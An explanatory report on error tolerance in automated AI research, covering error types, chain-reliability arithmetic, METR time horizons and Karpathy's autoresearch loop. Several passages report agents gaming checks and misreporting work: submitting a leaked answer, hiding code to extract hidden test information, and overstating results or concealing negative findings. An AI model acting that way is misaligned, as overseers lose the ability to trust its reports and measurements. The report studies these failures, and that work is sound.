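# How error-tolerant AI research and development is

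## What counts as an error in AI research, and why its cost is disputed

Artificial intelligence research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of making AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. It includes designing models, preparing the data they learn from, writing the code that trains them and measuring the results. People used to do all of this, but AI companies now give a growing share of it to agents, which are AI models that act in steps on their own. An agent writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to try next. Agents make mistakes, as people do. Some mistakes can be fixed in a few minutes with a rerun. Others pass for correct results, and later work builds on them, sometimes including training runs that cost millions of dollars. How error-tolerant AI R&D is depends on how common each kind of mistake is.

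Much of the interest in this question comes from a scenario that *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines at length. In this scenario, AI systems become able to do every part of AI R&D. They build better AI systems, which do better R&D, and so on. If progress accelerated in this way while the stock of computer chips stayed fixed, it would be a software-only intelligence explosion. All the gains would come from software, which here includes the model's structure, the training method, the data, and the tools and prompts around the finished model. Forethought finds such an explosion plausible and discusses two main obstacles. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation of AI could take months to train. Mistakes affect both, since a failed run uses as many chips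 and takes as long as a successful one.

### One round of research

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers how they work. They described a loop of forming a hypothesis, running an experiment, reading the results, and starting again. One task Owen discussed with them, for example, involved sparse attention. A language model predicts text one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and a component called attention lets it draw on earlier words. Standard attention compares every word with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. Sparse attention compares each word with only some of the earlier ones. The hypothesis is that a model with sparse attention will do about as well with less computation.

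Writing the code takes much longer than having the idea. All eight researchers described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, and one had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention.

Once the code runs, the researcher trains a small model with the new attention and an otherwise identical one with the old, then compares their training loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts the text it is learning from, and it falls as training goes on. Researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred math questions with known answers.

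If sparse attention holds up, the researcher repeats the comparison on a larger model, and perhaps on a larger one still, because a gain on a small model may not transfer to larger models or other data. In a 2024 interview, quoted at length in the LessWrong forum thread *How do top AI labs vet architecture algorithm changes*, Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, warned that a team working only at small scale can keep finding efficiency gains and end up with a method that does not scale. The team therefore has to keep paying for big runs as well.

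An idea that survives all this goes into a full training run, and the work continues after the run starts. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is an attempt to list everything that researchers at a frontier AI company do. It includes over sixty tasks in six categories. One group of tasks consists of watching runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge and getting the run back on course.

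### Five kinds of error

A round like this can go wrong in roughly five ways: the code crashes, the idea does not work, the code has a silent bug, an apparent gain is a false positive, or the whole project was a poor choice. These errors differ most in whether anyone notices them. A detected error shows up as a crash or a worse score before anyone builds on it, while an undetected error is mistaken for a correct result. Detection depends on checks, meaning any tests that accept or reject a piece of work, such as a unit test (a small automatic test of one piece of code), a benchmark score, a replication, or a human review.

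Crashes are relatively easy to handle because they can be detected automatically. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), a paper on faults in the shared code that AI researchers build on, counts exceptions, endless hangs and memory errors as crashes. Exceptions produce error messages, time limits catch hangs, and monitoring tools detect memory errors. After a crash, an agent can read the message, change the code and try again.

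Trying an idea that does not work is hardly an error, since nobody can know beforehand which ideas will work. The score normally shows that an idea failed, but not why. One of Owen's interviewees imagined telling an agent to implement a method from a paper, and getting back code that does not compile and a report of failure. The agent may just have made a mistake, so the interviewee asked, "are you willing to assume that architecture doesn't work"? Another mentioned methods that had never worked on small models but now work at large scale, so a small experiment can also lead researchers to reject a good idea. Nobody builds on a rejected idea, so the mistake does not spread, but a discovery is lost and usually no one finds out.

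A silent bug makes a program do the wrong thing without crashing or raising an error. Suppose the sparse-attention code is off by one position, so that the model can see the word it is supposed to predict. Training runs smoothly and the loss looks excellent. If a mistake instead disconnects the sparse attention entirely, the two models being compared score about the same, and the researcher concludes that sparse attention does not reduce quality. According to *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs* (2024), silent bugs often show up only as slow training or low accuracy, which are also symptoms of a mediocre idea. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* sorts silent bugs into nine categories and judges it infeasible to define a universal test that reliably catches them all.

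Researchers often find silent bugs because a result surprises them, so they are more likely to miss bugs that produce the results they expect. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, measured this bias among 1,036 applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. Applicants had to estimate the effect of a teaching programme from data in which the number 99 stood for a missing test score. Before doing so, they saw six earlier trials, all with positive effects. Those who forgot to remove the 99s on their first try got, at random, either a clearly negative effect (about −0.16 standard deviations) or a clearly positive one (about +0.15). The correct answer was roughly zero. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to spot the mistake when it produced the unexpected, negative result.

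The participants were people analysing a school trial, not agents training models, and the main analysis covers only the 807 who had shown basic coding skill. Still, the same habit in machine learning would remove the bugs that make a hypothesis look wrong and leave the ones that make it look right, which are the ones later work builds on.

A false positive can occur without a bug, because training starts from random numbers that affect the final score. *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs* cites a finding by Alahmari and colleagues that scores can vary by 3% to 7% between models trained on the same data with the same code. If sparse attention beats the old design by 2% in a single comparison, the gain may well be luck. Repeating the comparison with new random numbers would expose this, but each repeat takes as much compute as the original, so researchers are most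 tempted to skip the check when runs are most expensive.

A good score can also mislead because of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what it was meant to measure. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to learn from examples how to solve differential equations. The instructions happened to mention that one equation's exact solution was sin(πx). The agent submitted that formula without ever reading the training data, and its measured error was close to zero.

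Choosing the wrong direction is the hardest mistake to catch, because every step may be sound. Another agent in the same study worked on six related problems and was graded on its average score. Its worst score was −12.1, and none of the others was below −2.4. The agent noted in its log that this one problem dominated the result, tried once to improve it and failed, then spent its remaining budget on a problem where it was already ahead, raising that score from 0.38 to 0.79. The average rose only from −2.03 to −1.96. A reader of this log can at least see what went wrong, but Fei and colleagues point out that when an agent never considers a second hypothesis, the log contains nothing to compare with the first.

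Their study also gives a rough idea of how common different failures are. They ran eight combinations of model and surrounding software on 100 tasks from seven sciences, and had an AI judge search the records of all 800 runs for 45 patterns of failure. Engineering faults, such as crashes and broken commands, made up only 7.9% of the 12,712 instances the judge found. Most of the rest were failures of reasoning or reporting. In 78.1% of the runs the agent overstated its findings or concealed negative results, and in 82.5% it found a critical flaw in its own work but reported its conclusion unchanged.

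This last figure complicates the idea of a detected error, because the agent detected the flaw but anyone who reads only the agent's headline will still build on the result. The figure warrants some caution. Fei and colleagues are less confident in the patterns that concern an agent's judgement, including this one, and a count of failures does not measure how much harm each one does.

### Chains and searches

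Whether agents this fallible can do research on their own is disputed, and the dispute took a clear form in late 2025. The argument for strict reliability is that research is a deep chain. A researcher establishes A, explores from there and finds B, then C, and what they learn from C changes their approach to D. If A is wrong, the reason for trying B is gone too. Because small chances of failure compound along a chain, agents would need to complete tasks with something like 99.9% reliability, rather than the 50% or 80% at which the evaluation group METR usually reports their abilities. Self-driving cars are offered as a comparison. On this account, each part of driving is more or less solved, but together the parts do not make a dependable car.

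The other side answered that machine learning researchers, unlike surgeons, do not need that sort of reliability. Most experiments fail or show nothing, whoever runs them. A few large successes carry nearly all the value, so the number of failures before them hardly matters. A failed experiment also does little damage, because the agent can work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a limit on time and chips, and its supervisors can shut it down if it overruns.

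That answer seems right about crashes and about ideas that do not work. It is much weaker on silent bugs and false positives, because nobody shuts down a run that appears to be succeeding. Even errors that waste a limited amount of computing power can slow research. Douglas guessed in the 2024 interview that Google's Gemini programme would move perhaps five times faster with ten times the computing power. If he was right, chips were already scarce, and every wasted experiment delayed a better one.

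Both sides came to accept that how much errors matter depends on whether the search is broad or deep. In a broad search, many agents try separate ideas independently, so low reliability is tolerable. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success, twenty attempts have about a 99% chance of producing at least one success. In a deep search, the important result depends on a chain of findings, say four or more, each based on the one before, so a single bad finding can invalidate the result.

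Even a broad search needs a way to pick out the attempts that succeeded. Suppose 5 of 100 ideas are good, and a check accepts all the good ones but also 5% of the bad ones, which is its false acceptance rate. About ten ideas pass, and about half of those are worthless. A team that wants one improvement can tolerate this, since it only has to retest those ten. But if a team combines four findings, each from a separate search like this one, without retesting them, the chance that all four are real is about 7%. Cutting the false acceptance rate to 0.5% raises that chance to about 70%, even if the agents are no more reliable than before.

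Twenty copies of an agent are also not equivalent to twenty independent researchers. Fei and colleagues found much the same failures in all eight of their combinations. Overclaiming and circular validation (testing a method in a way that it cannot fail) were among the ten most frequent failures in every combination. If every copy overlooks the same hypothesis, running more copies does not broaden the search.

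Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much sustained work a major advance in AI research takes, and each side has said what would change its view. If a few hours were enough, the case for strict reliability would largely disappear, because a company could run many agents in parallel and keep the best result. Much the same would be true if one agent could finish a week's work in a single attempt. The case for tolerance depends on rare, large successes. If experiments turned out to have fairly even returns, there would be less gain to offset the failures.

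The strict side also raised an awkward objection in late 2025. If reliability matters so little, why were agents that already completed tasks 80% of the time not making one breakthrough after another in AI research? Breakthroughs may need depth, as the strict side believes. But an 80% success rate on tasks with a clear finish and an automatic score may also reveal little about performance on work that has neither, in which case the agents lacked judgement or good ideas more than reliability. The eight cases that follow, from five-minute experiments to frontier training runs, test this objection.

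## Long chains of steps: the arithmetic and METR's measurements

The argument for strict reliability is that the success rates of individual steps multiply. If an agent gets each of 20 independent steps right 80% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result, its chance of completing the project correctly is 0.8^20, or 1.2%. It would need about 87 full attempts on average to succeed once, or about 1,735 steps. With 99.9% reliability per step, the first attempt would succeed 98% of the time.

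The figure of 1,735 steps applies when nobody checks the work until step 20. Suppose instead that every step is followed by a check that is never wrong, and the agent redoes any step that fails. Each step then takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 tries on average, so the whole project takes an average of 25 steps. The agent makes mistakes at the same rate as before, but it now has to redo only one step after a mistake instead of all twenty.

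Less frequent checks fall in between. If a perfect check comes after every m steps, the agent has to get m steps right in a row before it can move on, and a project of n steps takes n/p^m steps on average, where p is the chance that a single step is right. In the example, that is 61 steps with a check after every fifth step and 186 with a check after every tenth, and each extra step between checks raises the average by a quarter.

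### When the check makes mistakes

Real checks let some wrong work through. Suppose the check accepts all correct work and 10% of wrong work. Out of 1,000 tries at a step, 800 are right and pass. The other 200 are wrong, and 20 of them pass. Of the 820 accepted tries, 20 are wrong, or 2.4%. The chance that a chain of 20 accepted steps contains no error is (800/820)^20, about 61%.

The project now takes about 24 steps, slightly fewer than with the perfect check, because the agent no longer has to redo all of its wrong work. Someone who tracked only speed would think the weaker check was better.

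In general, let p be the chance that a step is right, f the check's false acceptance rate, and a the share of correct work that it accepts. Then

share of accepted steps that are wrong = (1 − p)f / (pa + (1 − p)f)

and the chance that a chain of n steps is sound is one minus this share, raised to the power n. The formula is simpler in odds. Before the check, the odds that a step is wrong are (1 − p) to p, which is 1 to 4 in the example. The check multiplies these odds by f/a, here 0.1, and they become 1 to 40. A check that also rejects good work therefore does harm twice, since it costs extra tries and leaves a larger share of errors among the work it accepts.

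With a = 1, a chain of 20 steps is sound this often:

| Wrong work the check accepts | Agent right 80% of the time | Agent right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no check) | 1.2% | 36% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 59% |
| 10% | 61% | 90% |
| 1% | 95% | 99% |

Giving the weaker agent a check that catches nine errors in ten improves the chain's reliability more than switching to the stronger agent with no check. In effect, reliability then depends on the check's error rate instead of the agent's. For the chain to be sound 99% of the time, an unchecked agent would have to be right on 99.95% of steps. An agent that is right on 80% of steps can reach the same standard, but the check must be very accurate, letting through no more than about one in 500 of the agent's wrong steps.

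This arithmetic assumes that retries are independent and that the check misses errors at random. An agent that makes the same mistake on every try will never pass a good check, however often it retries. If the check can't detect that mistake, the error passes on the first try. For example, a test for crashes will miss a silent off-by-one error in the attention code every time. The arithmetic also assumes that someone can check a step when the agent takes it, which is often impossible for a choice of research direction.

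### How METR measures agents

Most of the evidence on how real agents cope with longer work comes from METR. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The method measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with a stated probability. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

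METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each scored automatically. The set grew from 170 tasks to 228 when METR (2026) revised it in January, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR times skilled professionals on the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that this did not produce a usable time for 29% of the tasks, so METR used an expert's estimate for those.

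An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

log(s / (1 − s)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here s is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and α and β are numbers fitted to each agent. Every doubling of t lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by β. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the fitted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

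In the 2025 study, 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons across models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so an error in its slope distorts the 80% figure even where the 50% figure is sound. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's data with a different statistical model, estimates that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

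A 50% success rate can also be an average over tasks that an agent always completes, tasks it always fails, and tasks where its results vary. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, it would have succeeded six times in a row on fewer than 2% of tasks and failed six times in a row on fewer than 2%.

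So retrying helps much less than the simple arithmetic implies, because it does nothing for tasks that the agent always fails. It helps only with the third of tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a simple model, a constant hazard rate, could explain METR's curves. In this model, an agent runs the same risk of failing for every minute a person would need for the task, however far it has already come. Its success rate then declines exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person one day has a 25% chance of completing one that would take two days.

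This is the same arithmetic as for the unchecked chain, with minutes in place of steps. Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Under the model, the horizon at success rate q is ln(q)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. This puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon. METR measured a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference that Ord considered within the margin of error. The 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, one working week, could therefore do tasks of about 35 minutes with 99% reliability and tasks of three or four minutes with 99.9% reliability.

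Ord noticed at the time that people did not fit the pattern. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would predict about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. One possible reason was that people are better at correcting their mistakes. Another was that the human curve combines people of different ability.

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate for agents too, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The analyst Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying when things fail, which has an extra parameter, k, that lets the hazard rate change over time. The rate is constant when k is 1, rises when k is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every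 model. The values cluster around 0.6 and changed little as models improved. For people, k was about 0.37.

If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power (t/T)^k. The formula gives these success rates:

| Task length, compared with the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99% | 96% | 88% |
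| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

If the hazard rate falls during a task, agents with a given 50% horizon finish more of the very long tasks than Ord first thought, but they also fail more of the short, easy ones. Those failures matter because a long project consists mostly of easy steps.

METR's data cannot directly show whether an agent's risk of failing falls as it works, perhaps because it finds and fixes its early mistakes. The curve compares success on short tasks with success on long ones, and does not record when in a task an agent went wrong. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of tasks with different constant hazard rates would look like a falling hazard rate. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour for some agent and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. The agent would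 succeed on 72% of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate fitted to that figure would predict about 4% success on ten-hour tasks, but the agent would succeed on 25%, nearly all of them of the easier kind, even if it never corrected a mistake. The tasks that GPT-5 always passed or always failed suggest that such differences between tasks are large.

Nguyen and Fithian add another reason for doubt. They estimated how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, without assuming the shape of the curve, and found it almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If the chance of failure were the same in every minute, an agent that succeeded on 99% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 86% of half-hour ones. Since the curve is nearly flat, time is a poor guide to difficulty in this range, where many steps of an ordinary experiment fall.

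### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

METR's own curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, with METR's slightly ahead. They agree around a 50% success rate but diverge sharply at very high and very low rates. According to Ord, the Weibull model's 99% horizon is one twentieth of the one METR's curve predicts. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the Weibull model with k = 0.6 gives a 99% horizon of about two minutes, so METR's curve would give about 40 minutes. The choice of model therefore greatly changes the estimate of how long the agent can be trusted to work without being checked. Ord slightly favours the Weibull model because he found it more plausible before considering the data, but he regards the 99% horizon as deeply uncertain.

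To be 95% confident that an agent fails fewer than 1% of tasks of a certain length, an evaluator needs to see it complete about 300 separate tasks of that length without a failure. For a failure rate below 0.1%, the evaluator needs about 3,000. METR has 228 tasks in all, ranging from seconds to many hours in length. Running each task more times would add little evidence, because agents tend to fail the same tasks again.

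The tasks would also have to be very short. METR says short tasks are harder to design and that reliable human completion times are harder to get for them. A few broken tasks would spoil the result. If three of the 228 tasks were impossible because of a setup fault, a perfect agent would score 98.7%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. That is a reasonable guess about how fast those horizons grow, but it doesn't establish how long they are now.

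Automatic scoring can also make the opposite error and accept work it should reject. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. This reward hacking put even the model's 50% horizon in doubt, because the measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. A claim of 99% reliability would need a scorer that almost never accepts work produced by cheating.

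The 50% horizons have wide margins of error. In a January note, METR (2026) put the usual uncertainty at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the best models. Two months later, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says this interval is so wide because agents could already complete nearly all the tasks in the test, few of the tasks were very long, and the human times for many of those long tasks were guesses.

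The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias, that stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

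### The November 2026 update

At the start of 2026, the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that were more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

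If the old fivefold gap still holds, an 80% horizon today would be about one working day. Each step in the worked example would then be a day's work, and the chain of 20 steps would be a month-long project. Agents could attempt much less in 2025, when an 80% step was a quarter of an hour. But without checks, the longer project would still succeed only about 1% of the time if the hazard is constant.

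Faster growth shortens the wait for reliable agents. With a constant hazard rate, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. Ord put that delay at about four years, based on the original study's seven-month doubling time. At 3.6 months per doubling, the delay is less than two years, or about three years if k = 0.6.

Models did less well on the update's judgment tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar task, a set of conceptual arguments with ratings,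 to examine Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September.

Models also improved on these tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" on evaluation design a year earlier, and now rates the newest ones, including Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. The details of the two accounts are hard to reconcile, but both describe models that are improving and not yet useful for this kind of work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

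In a chain of research steps, this weakness affects the checks, because designing an evaluation means building a check and scoring an argument means applying one. If agents become much better at producing work than at judging it, their own error rate falls while the check's error rate hardly changes. The table of chains above suggests how much that would limit them. This report later presents evidence on how well agents check research in practice.

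Results outside the test suite support the same conclusion. METR's earlier follow-up work found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that METR-style 80% horizons are 33 times longer than those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times longer than Google's. The METR figures in this comparison were estimated from another index of AI capability, not measured directly, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Even if the gap were a third as large, a METR-style horizon of one working day would correspond to well under an hour on the companies' internal measures.

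### Can agents recover from their mistakes?

METR's curves cannot separate recovery from differences between tasks, so controlled tests in which every step is equally simple give better evidence. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn, a model had to look up certain words and add their numbers to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

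Accuracy still fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers altered the record of the model's earlier answers so that it contained a chosen share of mistakes, then measured the model's accuracy on a later turn. The more mistakes the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason in writing before they answer were much less affected.

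This is the reverse of a falling hazard rate, because an error makes the next one more likely and so the risk grows along the chain. The 80% in the worked example would apply to an agent that has made no errors so far, and an agent with a few undetected errors would do worse. Most agents now use reasoning models, so the effect is less worrying than it was for the models that showed it most strongly. An easy precaution may be to give each step to a fresh copy of the model that sees only what it needs.

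Meyerson and colleagues took that precaution to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They used separate model calls for each move, giving the model the current position and the strategy to follow. For every move, they sampled answers until one led its nearest rival by a fixed number of votes, discarding any that showed signs of confusion, such as excessive length. The system completed all the moves without an error.

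Voting works here because it turns a moderately reliable step into an extremely reliable one at modest cost. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the right answer is first to gain a lead of v votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v)

For the 80% agent, requiring a lead of three votes raises the reliability of each step to 98.5% and takes about five answers per step. The chain of 20 steps is then correct 73% of the time, or 98% with a lead of five votes. The gain is much larger when single answers are already good. A model that gets one move in 500 wrong has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row, but with a required lead of three votes, its chance is about 99%.

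The formula works only if the right answer is the most common one. *LEAD*, a later paper on long puzzles, found that this condition can fail badly, because a model is nearly always right on most steps but consistently wrong on a few hard ones. Suppose it gives the right answer to one step only 30% of the time, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. With a required lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins 93% of the time. With a lead of five, it wins almost 99% of the time, so extra votes make the result worse. One step like this is enough to make the whole chain fail, however reliable the other steps are.

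Cutting the task into single steps makes such an error permanent, because the call that handles the next move receives only the current position, with no sign that anything is wrong. *LEAD* lets the model work several moves ahead before committing to one, so that the consequences of a bad move may expose it. This makes the steps somewhat less isolated but improves the check on each move.

The failures that Fei and colleagues found in every combination of model and software suggest that copies of a model could agree on a wrong answer at many steps of AI research. At many other steps, there are no matching answers to count. A position in the Towers of Hanoi has one best next move, so many copies can give the same answer. If twenty copies of an agent are asked which experiment to run next, they may give twenty different answers, several of them good, and the only way to find out which are good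 is to run some of the experiments.

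## Karpathy's autoresearch: many cheap experiments, most of them discarded

When an experiment takes five minutes, running it is often easier than working out whether it is a good idea. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released autoresearch, a small program that takes advantage of this. It has an agent spend the night unattended, trying to improve the training of a small language model.

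SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, explains that the program has three files. One prepares the data and measures the result, and the agent may not change it. Another holds the model and its training code, about 630 lines in all, and the agent may change anything there. The last contains a person's instructions in plain English. The agent first trains the unchanged model to get a score to beat, and then repeats four steps:

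1. It edits the training code, for example to make the model wider.
2. It trains a new model for five minutes.
3. It reads the validation loss, which is the loss on text the model did not train on.
4. If the loss is lower than the best so far, it keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

Each experiment trains for a fixed time, and about twelve fit into an hour. A change that slows training must therefore improve the model enough to make up for the lost steps. Autoresearch measures the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions.

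Karpathy's first published plot, which Garry's List reproduced, shows 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. In another overnight run, according to VentureBeat, his agent completed 126 experiments and lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes a two-day run of about 700 experiments that found 20 improvements.

Other people soon repeated the exercise. One user, writing for O'Reilly, left an agent running overnight on a rented chip, and it completed 40 runs. The agent kept nine changes and discarded 28, and three runs crashed. The loss fell by 5.9%. The biggest single gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, so that more updates fit into the five minutes. Red Hat (2026) ran 198 experiments, kept 29 and lowered the loss by 2.3%. SkyPilot gave its agent 16 chips instead of one. In eight hours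 the agent submitted about 910 experiments, around 700 of which produced valid results, and the loss fell from 1.003 to 0.974.

### Why most errors cost only minutes

A crash or a bad idea wastes at most one short run. In Red Hat's experiment, one change more than tripled the loss, to 3.2, and the agent went back to the previous version. SkyPilot's whole night of experiments cost less than $300, or about 30 cents each.

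*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe et al., 2026) tested how much the quality of the ideas matters. It gave nine methods three 24-hour runs each on the autoresearch task, starting from a loss of about 0.991. The crudest method chose settings at random. More than half of its trials ran out of memory, but each failure took less than 30 seconds, and the method still reduced the loss to 0.987. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, which could edit the code freely, reached 0.977, as did a standard tuning algorithm from 2011 that has no knowledge of language models. The best result, 0.974, came from combining Opus with another standard tuning algorithm.

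Kahn reports a criticism that autoresearch merely rediscovers AutoML, an older family of methods for automatic tuning. Karpathy replied that one of those methods, neural architecture search, was "totally useless by comparison", because an agent can write any code it likes and learn from earlier experiments. On this small task, these results favour the critics. They also show how well the loop tolerates errors, since even blind guessing makes some progress when the score reveals bad guesses within minutes.

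The user at O'Reilly also ran into an error that the score did not reveal. Each save triggered a linter, a tool that tidies code automatically, and the linter lowered one of the learning rates to 0.3 when it should have stayed at 0.5. Since the runs finished normally and gave plausible numbers, the agent carried on. The user found the fault only after nine experiments in a row had produced nothing worth keeping, and estimated that it had wasted about four hours of computing. The linter may not have caused the whole plateau, because SkyPilot's run also flattened out towards the end without this fault. But the user checked the logs only because progress had stopped, so the fault could have lasted all night if the wrong learning rate had happened to improve the score.

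### Forty changes that do nothing

The loop also has no defence against luck. Suppose an agent tries 40 changes, none of which has any effect. The scores still differ by chance. Let σ be the standard deviation of these differences, and assume they follow a normal distribution. The chance that no run beats the average by more than x standard deviations is

Φ(x)^40

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. This chance reaches 50% at x = 2.1, and the average advantage of the best run is about 2.2σ. So the luckiest of 40 useless changes typically looks 2.2σ better than it is. With 700 changes, the figure is about 3.1σ.

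Autoresearch compares each run with the best score so far, so it can keep several useless changes in one night. If all versions are equally good, the second score has a one-in-two chance of being the best yet, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. Counting the unchanged version as the first, the expected number of useless changes that the agent keeps out of 40 is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/41 ≈ 3.3

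This sum grows slowly, reaching only 6.1 after 700 useless changes. That happens to match the experience of one developer, Sharon, who complains in *How I Built Eval Tools for Karpathy's Autoresearch* of having six "improvements" after 700 experiments and no confidence in any of them. Sharon was promoting tools to fix the problem, but the arithmetic supports the complaint.

| Run | Experiments | Changes kept | Expected if no change had any effect |
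|---|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly | 40 | 9 | 3.3 |
| Karpathy, first plot | 83 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Red Hat | 198 | 29 | 4.9 |
| Karpathy, two days | about 700 | about 20 | 6.1 |
| Sharon | 700 | 6 | 6.1 |

Four of the five runs kept far more changes than luck alone would explain, so some of those changes must have been real gains. The last column is only a rough guide to how many of the kept changes brought no real gain. Many changes make the model worse, which leaves fewer chances for a useless one to pass. But each large real gain sets a new score to beat that owes less to luck, so useless changes can then pass more easily again.

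Karpathy's own plot contains a clearly false gain. Readers of a Hacker News thread posted by simonpure noticed that the last "improvement" was a change of random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, from 42 to 137. A new seed can change the result by chance, but it doesn't change the method. Epoch AI's tests, described later, found that agents can also exploit this kind of luck on purpose.

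A lucky score also hides real gains. If the best score so far is 2.2σ better than that version's true performance, a change that improves the model by 1σ has only about a 12% chance of beating it. If it fails, the agent discards a good idea because an earlier, useless one was lucky. Takagi adds in *Building Infrastructure for Autonomous Research* that when later experiments build on a false gain, the error can spread through a night's work in hours, too fast for human review.

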